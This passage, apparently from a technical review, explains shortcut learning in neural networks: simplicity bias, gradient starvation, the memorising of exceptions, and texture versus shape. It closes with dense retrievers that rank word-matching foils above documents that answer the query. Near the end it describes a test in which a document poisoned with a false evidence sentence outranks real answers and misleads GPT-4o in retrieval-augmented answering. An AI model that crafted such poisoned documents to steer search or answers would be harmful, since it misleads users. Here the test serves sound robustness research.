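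Shah and colleagues also proved a result of this kind for a network with one hidden layer and a very specific dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended it to a broad class of data in which the cues are independent once the label is fixed. If only one cue can separate the classes with a single threshold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending on that cue alone, provided training converges and some technical conditions hold.

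Such total reliance on one cue is probably an extreme case, because these datasets offer a simple cue that is cleanly separate from the rest of the input. Natural cues are rarely so simple or separate. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, for instance, used both the bird and the background.

### Colour against shape, size and orientation

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared four cues that people would recognise: colour, size, shape and orientation. The training pictures showed simple objects on a black background, and the four cues always varied together, so any one of them was enough to give the right label. The test pictures mixed the cues in every combination, so a network's answers showed which one it had used.

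All three kinds of network relied most on colour. Two classified almost entirely by colour, and their accuracy on the other cues stayed at chance. The third, a 20-layer ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The result was stable over ten random starting points, and when the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied most on size. In a similar test with photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender and more on gender than on age, though these three cues together did not fully account for their accuracy.

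To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can compute it for every output, so they approximated it with the size of the smallest network that could learn the labels for one cue with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
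| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The cues rank in the same order by complexity as by use. With four cues, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24, so the match is only suggestive.

A network is more likely to use a simple cue because complex functions take up very little of its parameter space, so training is more likely to end at a simple function. This space has one dimension per parameter, and many points in it classify the training pictures perfectly. Earlier theoretical work found that picking parameters at random produces a function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the complexity of f and a and b are constants.

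Training does not pick parameters at random, though, and an upper bound shows only that complex functions are rare. Scimeca and colleagues tested the idea more directly by taking networks that already classified by one cue, shifting their parameters by varying amounts and retraining them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had used colour went back to colour even after large shifts. Those that had used another cue moved towards colour as the shift grew, and those that had used orientation did so most easily. This would be expected if solutions based on colour fill most of the surrounding parameter space.

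### Is "easy" just another word for "chosen"?

Using availability to explain why networks prefer a cue can easily become circular. If the only evidence that colour is easy to learn is that networks use it, then that ease cannot explain why they use it. Hermann and colleagues come close to this problem when they describe availability as whatever makes a model use a cue more than its statistics justify. Amplifying a cue avoids the problem because the experimenter sets the amplification factor in advance. For natural cues, researchers need a measure of availability that does not depend on which cue the network ends up using.

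In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how easily different visual properties could be read from a network before training. They fed pictures of coloured, textured shapes to networks with random parameters, then fitted a linear classifier to the activity in the upper layers to test each property's linear decodability, meaning how well the classifier could identify it. Colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these properties predicted the label equally well. Colour came to dominate shape, and shape came to dominate texture, matching the order of decodability in the untrained networks.

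In another experiment, networks learned from strings of ones and zeros that contained an easy cue and a hard one. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to read the easy cue. The hard cue required an exclusive-or, a test of whether exactly one of two conditions holds, which no weighted sum can express. Networks relied more on the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time and the hard cue was right 90% of the time. Again, the easy cue had been easier to decode before training.

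Similar measurements exist for language models, which are usually pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on a particular task. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that how easily a feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain for it together predict how much the fine-tuned model uses it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency when models learn from rewards. The accuracy of a linear classifier is a crude measure of how easy a feature is to extract, since it does not show how much effort the extraction took. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring that effort by how compactly the labels can be encoded, given the network's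 internal activity.

Description length also yields the most exact prediction so far. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to encode the training labels in as few bits as possible. Each rule has a fixed cost L, the bits needed to describe it, and a cost c for every label that it predicts imperfectly. With N training examples, the total is L + Nc. A simple shortcut has a low L and a high c, while the core rule has a high L and a low c, so the core rule becomes cheaper when

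N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (c_shortcut − c_core).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortcut takes 200 bits plus 0.3 per label, and the core rule takes 2,000 bits plus 0.1 per label. The switch from the shortcut to the core rule then comes at 1,800/0.2 = 9,000 examples, where the two totals are equal.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, with the digit's colour available as a shortcut. They estimated L for each cue by training networks on data in which only that cue predicted the label. From these estimates, they predicted how many examples networks would need before switching from one cue to another when all cues were present. Across all the configurations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

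Researchers also added watermarks to the digit images. These predicted the label better than the digit did, but they came in many patterns, and a network had to memorise each one. On small datasets, simplicity bias kept networks from using this unreliable cue. With enough data, networks switched from the digit to the watermarks.

These results rebut the charge of circularity, because a cue could be easy to learn alone and still lose when it competes with others. They don't show that ease is a property of the cue alone, since Marty and colleagues measure L by how quickly a given kind of network learns the cue, and a different network could give a different value.

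### The dispute over texture and shape

The best-known natural case is the claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. These networks, which scan images with small filters, might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested the claim with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks mostly named the object that supplied the texture, while people mostly named the one that supplied the shape.

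Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that this comparison was uneven. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled a much larger area than the shape. It also carried colour and fragments of outline from its source object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

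Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted global or local shape by cutting pictures into a coarse or fine grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture by smoothing away fine detail, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy each retained.

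| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The claim about local shape rests on comparing accuracy losses under different image alterations, which is risky because the alterations differ in strength. In their own measurements, the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while smoothing at nearly the strength used in the test left about 52% of the texture. Networks might lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because it removes more of the cue it targets.

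Comparisons within a column are safer, since people and networks were tested on the same altered pictures. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20%, so this network depends on texture more than people do. It also depends more on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture came closer to human performance in every column, which is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks have a built-in texture bias.

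The two experiments also test different things. Removing a cue shows whether a network can manage without it, while a conflict shows which cue prevails when both are present. A network could follow texture in every conflict and still recognise most objects by shape once the texture is gone. The 2019 result is therefore about conflicts in which texture fills the whole picture. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake that bears on how much of this result comes from the area the texture covers. The more those researchers faded the background texture, the more often networks classified the images by shape.

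## Why does more training not bring the model back to the better evidence?

A model that has learned the easy cue still gets some training examples wrong, which keeps the loss above zero. Further training can correct these mistakes by teaching the model to use the core evidence, but this depends on how much influence those examples have and whether the model can fit them in some other way.

### Examples lose influence once the model gets them right

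Gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss. For an example with margin m, the size of this slope is 1/(1 + e^m), which equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model gets the example wrong, 0.5 at 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. An example that the model already gets right with confidence therefore has almost no further effect on the parameters.

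A small calculation with invented figures shows the effect on the core evidence. The training set has 95 majority and 5 minority examples, and the model's score is a weighted sum of two cues, each with the value +1 or −1. The core cue always agrees with the label, while the shortcut agrees only in the majority examples. So far the model has put weight only on the shortcut, which gives the majority examples a margin of m and the minority examples a margin of −m. All 100 examples push the core weight up. The majority examples also push the shortcut weight up, while the minority examples push it down.

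| Majority margin | Slope, majority example | Slope, minority example | Total push on core weight | Total push on shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0 |

At a margin of 2.94, the two groups' effects on the shortcut weight cancel out, and it stops growing. By then the push towards the core evidence has fallen by four fifths, and half of what is left comes from five examples. The remaining push means that further training would eventually shift the weight to the core cue in this simple model. Shrinking gradients alone therefore explain a delay, but a lasting failure needs another cause, such as a shortcut without exceptions in the training data or a way to fit the exceptions without the core evidence.

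### Gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess book in which red arrows always mark the best moves. A network that takes the shortcut of following the arrows makes no mistakes on the games in the book, so nothing in its training pushes it to learn chess. They are less concerned that the network learns the arrows than that it then learns nothing else.

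The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class in which every example contains feature A and a share q of the examples also contains feature B. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the label. Suppose training stops as soon as the network gives every example in the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. On an input that contains only B, the probability of the right label is then at most

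1 / (1 + e^(−q log((1 − δ)/δ))).

If training stops at 99.99% and one example in ten contains B, the limit is 72%. If one in a hundred contains B, the limit is 52%, barely better than guessing. Each example with both features raises A's and B's contributions to the score equally, while each example with only A raises A's contribution by at least as much and leaves B's unchanged. B's contribution therefore never exceeds q times A's, where q is the fraction of examples that contain B, provided it starts at or below that level.

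More training raises this limit, but the score grows only roughly with the logarithm of training time. If B appears in one example in ten, A's contribution would have to rise from 9.2 to 92 before the limit for B alone could reach 99.99%, which would take about 10^36 times as long. The proof assumes that the two classes activate different neurons from the start, which may not be true of real networks.

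Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tried this on photographs, brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat pictures. A standard network correctly classified every modified picture in training and testing, but only 43.2% of the unmodified test pictures. They conclude that brightness kept the network from learning what cats and dogs look like. The accuracy figure doesn't fully establish this, because a network that had learned to recognize whiskers but gave brightness more weight could fail in the same way.

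Pezeshki and colleagues gave the idea a general definition. They approximated a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters, the same approximation that underlies the kernel argument about cue size. For each training example, they recorded how much each parameter affects the score and multiplied the result by the label. A singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent directions, then yields a set of features. Feature j has a strength s_j, which measures how prominent it is across the training data, and a weight u_ij in each example i. The network's response to the feature is

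z_j = Σ_i u_ij y_i ŷ_i,

where ŷ_i is the score of example i. The response is thus a weighted sum of margins. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In words, strengthening feature i reduces the network's final response to feature j, although feature j itself is unchanged.

Their theorem covers two coupled features, the first stronger than the second (s_1 > s_2). Coupled means that examples which mainly carry one feature also carry a little of the other. With cross-entropy and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the stronger feature always starves the weaker one. This holds at the optimum that training approaches, so a longer run would not undo it.

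The theorem requires two labels, weak coupling and a network that stays close to its linear approximation. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which could be small. Its features are mathematical directions that need not correspond to anything like "bird" or "background". Hermann and colleagues add that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem cannot separate their effects.

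Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

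Starvation can be helpful when the dominant features are as reliable in deployment as they were in training. Ignoring the weaker features can then protect a network from overfitting, which means learning patterns that appear in its training examples only by chance.

### Memorising the exceptions

Most real shortcuts have exceptions, and Waterbirds has 240. Networks often fit the exceptions in their training data perfectly and still fail on new ones. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reproduced this with a model simple enough for them to prove why it happens.

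In their data, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. Each input is a list of d numbers,

x = (Bz, y, ε_1, …, ε_(d−2)),

where B is a factor that makes the shortcut large and each ε is random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The second number is the core evidence, and it is the label itself. A model that used only this number would never make a mistake, and the shortcut adds no information to it. The common explanation of shortcut learning, that the shortcut improves predictions on the training data, therefore does not apply.

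Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9, then tested it on data with ρ = 0.1. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, it classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It correctly classified about 90% of new majority examples and about 30% of new minority examples. The training loss had fallen to around 10^−9, so stopping training too early does not explain the errors.

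Even after a model classifies every training example correctly, its cross-entropy loss stays above zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights. Soudry and colleagues showed that a linear model's weights still settle into a fixed direction, called the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Longer training brings the model closer to it, whether or not it relies on the core evidence.

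An example with invented figures shows why the model can end up relying on the shortcut. Suppose there are 2,000 training examples, 5 of them minority examples, and each input contains 1,000 noise values. The shortcut is again +10 or −10. If the model puts a weight of 1 on the core evidence and 0 on everything else, every example has a margin of exactly 1, and the sum of squared weights is 1.

Suppose the model instead puts a weight of 0.3 on the shortcut. Majority examples then have a margin of 3 and minority examples a margin of −3. To correct the minority margins, the model can multiply each minority example's noise values by its label and by 0.006, then add the results to the noise weights. The squares of a minority example's noise values sum to about 1,000, so this adds about 6 to its margin and brings it to 3. A majority example's noise is unrelated to these weights and mostly cancels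 out, so its margin typically moves by only about 0.4. Every example is then almost certain to have a margin above 1. The squared weights sum to 0.09 for the shortcut and about 0.18 for the noise, or about 0.27 in all, far below the 1 that the core evidence needs.

The proof turns on this difference in growth. With d inputs, memorised noise helps the examples it came from by an amount proportional to d, but disturbs the others only in proportion to the square root of d. Puli and colleagues proved that, with n training examples and k minority examples, the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core evidence with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that

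- n is large enough and k is less than n/10,
- d is at least C_1 k log(3n), and
- B is greater than C_2 √(d/k),

where C_1 and C_2 are constants. The model can satisfy these conditions with fewer weights than training examples, so an excess of parameters is not necessary for shortcut learning.

A new minority example has different noise values, so the memorised noise is useless. The shortcut outweighs the core evidence, and the theorem implies accuracy of at most 50% on minority examples.

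The theorem probably does not cover the 1,000-example run. The run has about 100 minority examples, right at the limit for k, and k log(3n) is about 800, so the condition on d would hold only if C_1 were below 0.38. If so, the run shows that the effect also occurs outside the theorem's conditions, but the theorem does not fully explain the run. Slow convergence may contribute, since the model learns the large shortcut faster at the start of training.

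Another theorem by Puli and colleagues shows that the training data contain enough information to identify the core evidence. If there are more examples than input dimensions, the only linear model that gives every training example the same positive margin is the one that uses the core evidence alone. The preference for large margins steers training away from this model. Puli and colleagues built loss functions based on the theorem.

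Puli and colleagues also looked at CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points between two combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay. The best model came from the 13th pass through the data in the run with the larger values, when the loss was still about 0.4 in both groups. They suggest that the larger values kept the margins from growing. This fits their theory, although two runs cannot rule out other effects of the same settings.

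### Why do linear models look unbiased in one study and biased in another?

Puli and colleagues' linear model relies on a shortcut only ten times as large as the core evidence, whereas Hermann and colleagues found that purely linear networks were almost unbiased even when the shortcut was 32 times as large. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in the data, the loss and the definition of bias.

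Noise is the most important difference. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the two cues determine the whole input, so there is no independent noise with which to memorise exceptions. The effect of removing noise from Puli and colleagues' data is easy to work out. With weights w_z and w_y on the two remaining inputs, the maximum-margin solution has to satisfy

w_y + B w_z ≥ 1 for majority examples, and w_y − B w_z ≥ 1 for minority examples.

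Adding the two conditions gives w_y ≥ 1, so the smallest weights that satisfy both are w_y = 1 and w_z = 0. One minority example in the training data is enough to eliminate the shortcut, however large B is. Ahuja and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2021 for linear models with perfect core evidence. Puli and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the absence of noise.

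The choice of loss also matters. Hermann and colleagues used squared error, which penalises a score for being too far on the right side as well as for being on the wrong side. The size of a cue does not affect the predictions of a linear model that minimises squared error, because multiplying a cue by 32 divides its best weight by 32. On Puli and colleagues' data, such a model would use only the core evidence, since a weight of 1 on it reproduces every label exactly.

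Cross-entropy would probably have made little difference in Hermann and colleagues' data. The core feature matches the label only 90% of the time, so no linear model can classify all 3,200 training examples correctly. The weights therefore have a finite optimum instead of growing forever, so the maximum-margin argument does not apply.

Hermann and colleagues define bias as how much more a model relies on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier does. In their data, the optimal classifier uses both cues, but in Puli and colleagues' data it ignores the shortcut, so any reliance on the shortcut there is excessive.

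*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* seems to complicate this picture, because it finds that linear networks favour shortcuts even under squared error. The paper models the training data as clusters, with large clusters for the majority groups and small ones for the minority groups. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the network's weight in the direction of a cluster has the size

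πr / (V + πr²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, r is the distance of its centre from the origin and V is the average variance within clusters. Take r = 1, a majority cluster with 47.5% of the data and a minority cluster with 2.5%. If V is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. If V is 1, they are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13 to 1. With no variance, the two weights would be equal. The paper therefore calls it risky to assume small variance, as Hermann and colleagues did in their proof that linear networks are unbiased.

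The paper also proves that a very strong penalty on large scores makes cross-entropy weight the directions in the same proportions as squared error does. Since squared error can also favour the shortcut, training towards large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. But the network in this analysis is the best linear fit to the training distribution, and Hermann and colleagues measure bias against essentially the same fit, so by their measure it would have no bias. It favours the shortcut because noise blurs the core evidence, which makes some use of the shortcut statistically sensible as long as conditions stay the same.

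| Work | Loss | Core evidence | Noise beyond the cues | What the linear model relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues | squared error | right 90% of the time | none | both cues, about as much as the optimal classifier |
| Ahuja and colleagues | cross-entropy | perfect | none | core evidence |
| Puli and colleagues | cross-entropy | perfect | 298 values | mainly the shortcut |
| *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* | squared error | blurred by noise | in every direction | mainly the directions of large clusters |

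Real images and texts contain plenty of incidental detail that a network can memorise, and classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. In both respects, typical training resembles Puli and colleagues' setup more than Hermann and colleagues'.

### When every example is new

Memorisation helps only if the same examples appear again. If every training step uses fresh data, memorising noise doesn't help, and the minority examples keep pushing the model towards the core evidence. The outcome then depends on how long the model takes to learn that evidence.

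In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured this with parity functions. Each input is a list of values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of several of them. Changing any one of those several values flips the label, and no smaller set of them predicts it, which makes parity hard to learn. The shortcut is the product of a smaller set of other values, and it agrees with the label most of the time.

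The network learned the core evidence more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more predictive, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core evidence caused a delay. Making the shortcut agree with the label more often made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose steeply. With unlimited fresh data, the network still learned the core evidence perfectly eventually, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. On datasets of limited size, the delay was associated with worse final performance.

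In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove what happens in the simplest case of this kind. Each input has d values of +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, so it is positive if the first two values differ and negative if they are the same. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a share λ of examples. All other values are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on fresh batches with the logistic loss.

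Learning goes through three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden neuron, the weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight.
- **Phase Ib** is also short. The two weights now reinforce each other, so the shortcut's influence grows exponentially. The core evidence can grow at a similar rate, but it starts far behind, because neither of the first two values predicts anything alone. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions on typical inputs follow the shortcut entirely.
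- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have large margins and therefore small gradients. This slows the growth of the shortcut, but it suppresses the core evidence much more severely, by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

The theorem covers a training run about as long as the network would need to learn the XOR rule without a shortcut. With high probability, accuracy at the end of the run is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for some positive constant C. As d grows, these accuracies tend to 1 and 0. The theorem does not cover training that continues much longer.

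The proof also requires the minority share λ to shrink to zero faster than 1/log d as d grows, because the shortcut must keep growing throughout the run. In the calculation with 95 majority and 5 minority examples, the shortcut stopped growing at a margin of log(95/5) = 2.94. In general, it stops at log((1 − λ)/λ), which rises as λ falls. The condition describes a series of increasingly large problems, so we cannot use it to tell whether a single dataset such as Waterbirds qualifies.

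LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network does recover when the minority share is constant. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough minority share, the shortcut's weights grew, overshot the balance point and shrank again. Several neurons then learned the XOR rule around step 500.

They also analysed an idealised version with a single neuron, in which the shortcut starts at its balance point and the core evidence starts very small. The number of steps until the core evidence overtakes the shortcut is

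log(√g / w_0) / (2ηλ(1 − λ)g), with g = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where w_0 is the initial weight of the core evidence and η is the learning rate. For w_0 = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the formula gives these figures:

| Minority share | Margin at the balance point | Steps until the core evidence overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | about 250 |
| 1% | 4.6 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | about 8,100 |

So more training can bring a model back to the core evidence, but it takes longer when the exceptions are rarer. The formula leaves out the interaction between neurons and assumes a supply of new minority examples, which a fixed dataset cannot provide.

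The shortcut stays in the network even after recovery. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, some neurons specialised in the XOR rule while others kept following the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues had found the same division, and a linear classifier could still read the shortcut from the network's last hidden layer after the network had learned the core evidence. High accuracy on both groups therefore does not prove that a network has discarded the shortcut.

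## Why do search models rank matching words above the answer?

A search model should rank a document that answers a question above one that only repeats its words. Older search methods cannot do this reliably because they score documents by the words they share with the query. The standard one, BM25, counts how often the query's words occur in each document and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrievers compare learned vectors instead of words, and *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) presents them as an alternative to relying on word overlap. Dense retrievers still favour matching words, partly because of how they score documents.

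### One vector per document

In a dense retriever, a language model produces the vectors, and the score for a query q and a document d is the inner product of their vectors e_q and e_d,

s(q, d) = ⟨e_q, e_d⟩,

which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. In the baseline of *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), for example, every text becomes 1,024 numbers, scaled so that the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The retriever computes the document vectors before any query arrives, which makes searching a large collection fast.

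One vector has to serve every question anyone might ask about the document. An article about a video game can answer questions about its publisher, release date and composer. The game's name matters for all of these questions, but the publisher's name matters for only one, so a good general summary will represent the game more strongly than the publisher.

Length makes this worse. Some retrievers form the document vector by averaging a vector h_t for each of the T words or word pieces in the text. Leaving aside any rescaling, the score is then

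s(q, d) = (1/T) Σ_t ⟨e_q, h_t⟩,

so each word counts for less as the document grows. Take a document of nine equally long sentences, and suppose that the query scores 0.9 against the sentence with the answer and 0.1 against each of the others. The document scores 0.19. A short text that scores 0.6 throughout, because it keeps repeating the game's name, easily beats it. Other retrievers take the vector at a special marker at the start of the text instead of an average, but they too have to fit everything into one vector.

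### Separating the answer from its surroundings

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured these preferences one at a time. To control where each fact appeared, they built documents from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts with labelled relations. Each label links a head entity, such as a person, to a tail entity, such as the university that educated that person. A template turns the head and the relation into a question, and the tail is the answer. They kept only questions for which a single sentence contained both entities, so that they could move that evidence sentence, remove it or surround it with sentences that mentioned neither entity.

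Each test used 250 questions, with two documents per question.

| Test | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Answer presence | Opens with the evidence sentence | Opens with a sentence that has the head entity but not the answer |
| Position | Evidence sentence at the start | Same sentence at the end |
| Literal match | Same short form of the name as in the question | Longer form of the name |
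| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence and the rest of the text |
| Repetition | Evidence and two more sentences with the head entity | Evidence and two sentences without it |

In every test, the six main retrievers usually preferred the first document. The exception was the original version of Contriever, which on average scored documents without the answer higher. It was trained on unlabelled text to treat pieces of the same document as matches, so its training did not distinguish answers from other passages on the same topic. Position preference was also strong. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trace much of it to where the evidence appears in the training data.

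Only the answer-presence test has a wrong choice, because in the other four tests both documents contain the answer. A person might well prefer the shorter one. These preferences become a problem when they outweigh the presence of the answer, and Fayyaz and colleagues found that brevity, literal matching and position often had a stronger effect than the answer did.

They measured strength with a paired t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. It ranged from about 13 to 17 in the literal-match test. With 250 pairs, that means an average difference of 0.84 to 1.09 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, retrievers scored the matching name higher in roughly 80% to 86% of pairs. Comparisons between tests are less reliable because the size of an effect depends on how drastic the change was. Moving a sentence from the start of a document to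 the end, for example, is about the largest change of position possible.

### The combined test

In the hardest test, Fayyaz and colleagues put all the easy cues in a document that doesn't contain the answer. One question asks who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first document, called the foil, is short. It starts with the game's title, repeats it, and then mentions that the game had mixed reviews. The second document identifies Ubisoft as the publisher, but places this information between two copies of the same sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria.

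| Retriever | Answer-bearing document scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search data | 0.8% |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

Even the best model got only 20 of the 250 pairs right. The failures are ranking reversals like those in the emotion-cause data, but far more frequent. ColBERTv2 keeps a separate vector for each word piece and matches them individually, yet it still failed in more than nine pairs out of ten, so compressing a document into one vector cannot fully explain the failures.

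Both the foils and the documents that should outrank them are synthetic. Few people write a text that gives a title twice and then says almost nothing, although someone trying to manipulate a search engine might. Eight of the nine sentences in the answer-bearing document come from an unrelated text, so a retriever that scores documents by their main topic has good reason to rank it low. The test shows how retrievers behave in an extreme conflict between matching words and the answer, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary searches go wrong. On Natural Questions, a standard benchmark of real search queries, Dragon+ had a recall of 74% in its top ten results from 2.7 million passages.

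Fayyaz and colleagues also gave the documents to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers questions using retrieved text. Given the document containing the answer, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini answered 88.0%. Given the foil, both models were slightly less accurate than with no document, because they sometimes replied that the document did not contain the information.

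Adding a false evidence sentence to the foil, such as one naming Electronic Arts as the publisher, did more damage. Five of the six main retrievers ranked this poisoned document higher in every pair, and giving it to the language models reduced their performance by 34% compared with giving them no document. Some of this loss may have come from the prompt, which instructed the models to answer from the document and did not allow them to question it.

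### Do embeddings from large language models separate meaning from wording?

The main retrievers in those tests are small by current standards. Many newer ones start from large language models, and Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, examined the vectors that such models produce, known as embeddings. Their test uses three texts. The anchor a might be "Justin Fleming was originally from", and the paraphrase p says that he was native to a place. The distractor x resembles the anchor in wording but concerns another person, Andrew Durante. A model passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Over N triplets, the success rate at a given layer is

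SR = (1/N) Σ 1[dist(a, p) < min(dist(a, x), dist(p, x))],

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the three distances came in random order, the rate would be one third.

Rizwan and colleagues measured how well each layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 separated paraphrases from distractors, in versions with and without instruction training. Later layers did better than early ones, but the improvement was not steady. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all words, success often dipped around the middle of the network before recovering. Instruction training made little difference up to the middle layers and helped more in later ones. Some failures remained even in the last layers.

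The middle layers seem to have lost some of the wording before they have organised the meaning. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify each input word from its vector. Words were hardest to identify in about the same layers where the failures peaked, which suggests that the failures don't come from holding on to the exact words. Performance on many tasks that depend on meaning was also weak in these layers.

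They also tested two models trained specifically to produce embeddings, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter version of KaLM. Both were almost perfect on triplets from the CounterFact dataset, like the one about Justin Fleming, but did much worse on SugarCrepe++, a dataset of picture captions with small changes. In one triplet, the anchor describes people near a table with open pizza boxes, and in the distractor the boxes are closed. In another, a motorcycle is parked inside a building in the anchor and outside it in the distractor. The models did best when the main object changed and did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed.

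Rizwan and colleagues attribute the difference to how embedding models learn. Training pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart, and a model can often do this by using the easiest difference, such as a different person or object. CounterFact's distractors differ from the anchor in this way, so a model can succeed by tracking names. In the terms used for images, the entity is a highly available cue, and "open" or "inside" is less available.

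The success rate doesn't show whether a model fails because it overrates shared words or because it represents attributes weakly. The result is the same for a searcher who needs those attributes. The failure probably matters most where documents resemble one another. *RARE* (2026) found that dense retrievers' lead over BM25 narrowed in collections of financial, legal and patent documents, which overlap heavily.

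Some metrics also use embeddings to grade summaries. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of a summary with those of a reference text, scored a word-matching distractor at least as high as the real summary in 64% of Rizwan and colleagues' examples. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text, did so in 20%.

### Tests of current retrievers

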